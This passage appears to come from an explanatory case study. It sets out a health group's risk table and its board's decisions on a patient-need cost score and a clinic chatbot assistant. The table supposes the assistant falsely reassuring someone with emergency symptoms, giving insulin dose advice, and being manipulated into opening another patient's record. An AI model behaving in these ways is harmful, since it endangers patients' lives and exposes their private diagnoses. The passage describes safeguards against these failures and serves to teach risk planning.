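|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accurate cost score passes over very ill patients who have cost little | Death | Almost certain; the group can count such patients in last year's records | Stop using cost as the target |
| 2 | A coordinator ends a place because the visits are working | Death | High; a guess, but the review rule makes it routine | Speak to the nurse first, and phone the patient two weeks after visits stop |
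| 3 | The assistant reassures someone with emergency symptoms | Death | Unknown; a guess | Ordinary software shows the emergency number for listed symptoms, and the assistant never judges urgency |
| 4 | A patient changes an insulin dose on the assistant's word | Death | Unknown; a guess | Send questions about doses to a pharmacist |
| 5 | Managers cut care for low scorers | Serious illness | Moderate; a guess | Produce a list of 800 names and no other scores |
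| 6 | A patient gets the assistant to open someone else's record | Exposure of a diagnosis | Attempts are likely; a guess | Ordinary software fetches only the logged-in patient's letters |
| 7 | Doctors add diagnoses to move patients up | A patient with slightly greater need loses a place | High; borrowed from insurance schemes | Check new diagnoses near the cut-off |
| 8 | The assistant gives the wrong opening hours | A wasted journey | Moderate; a guess | Take the hours from the clinics' own timetable |

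The board decides not to build the cost score. It pays for nurses to assess 1,000 patients chosen at random from those without a nurse. The data scientists will then fit a points formula and a machine-learning model to those assessments. The six-month trial will compare both with the doctors' letters. The letters will stay in use unless one of the new methods meets the limits for remote and poor districts and finds patients in greater need. If the formula and the model do equally well, the group will use the formula.

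Some patients who need a nurse still won't get one. The board accepts this risk only if a nurse regularly phones those with the greatest need. The record includes the finance director's objection to the cost.

The board approves a narrower assistant for a trial at one clinic. It will answer questions about appointments, explain letters and send reminders, and the developers won't tune it on patients' ratings. The patient-safety officer points out that a fixed list of symptoms will miss people who describe chest pain in their own words, such as "an elephant sitting on me", so the developers add such phrases to the 3,000 test conversations the assistant has to pass before the trial. For the first three months, a nurse will read every conversation the same day. This is too slow to save someone having a heart attack, but the group will learn how often patients report emergencies to the assistant.
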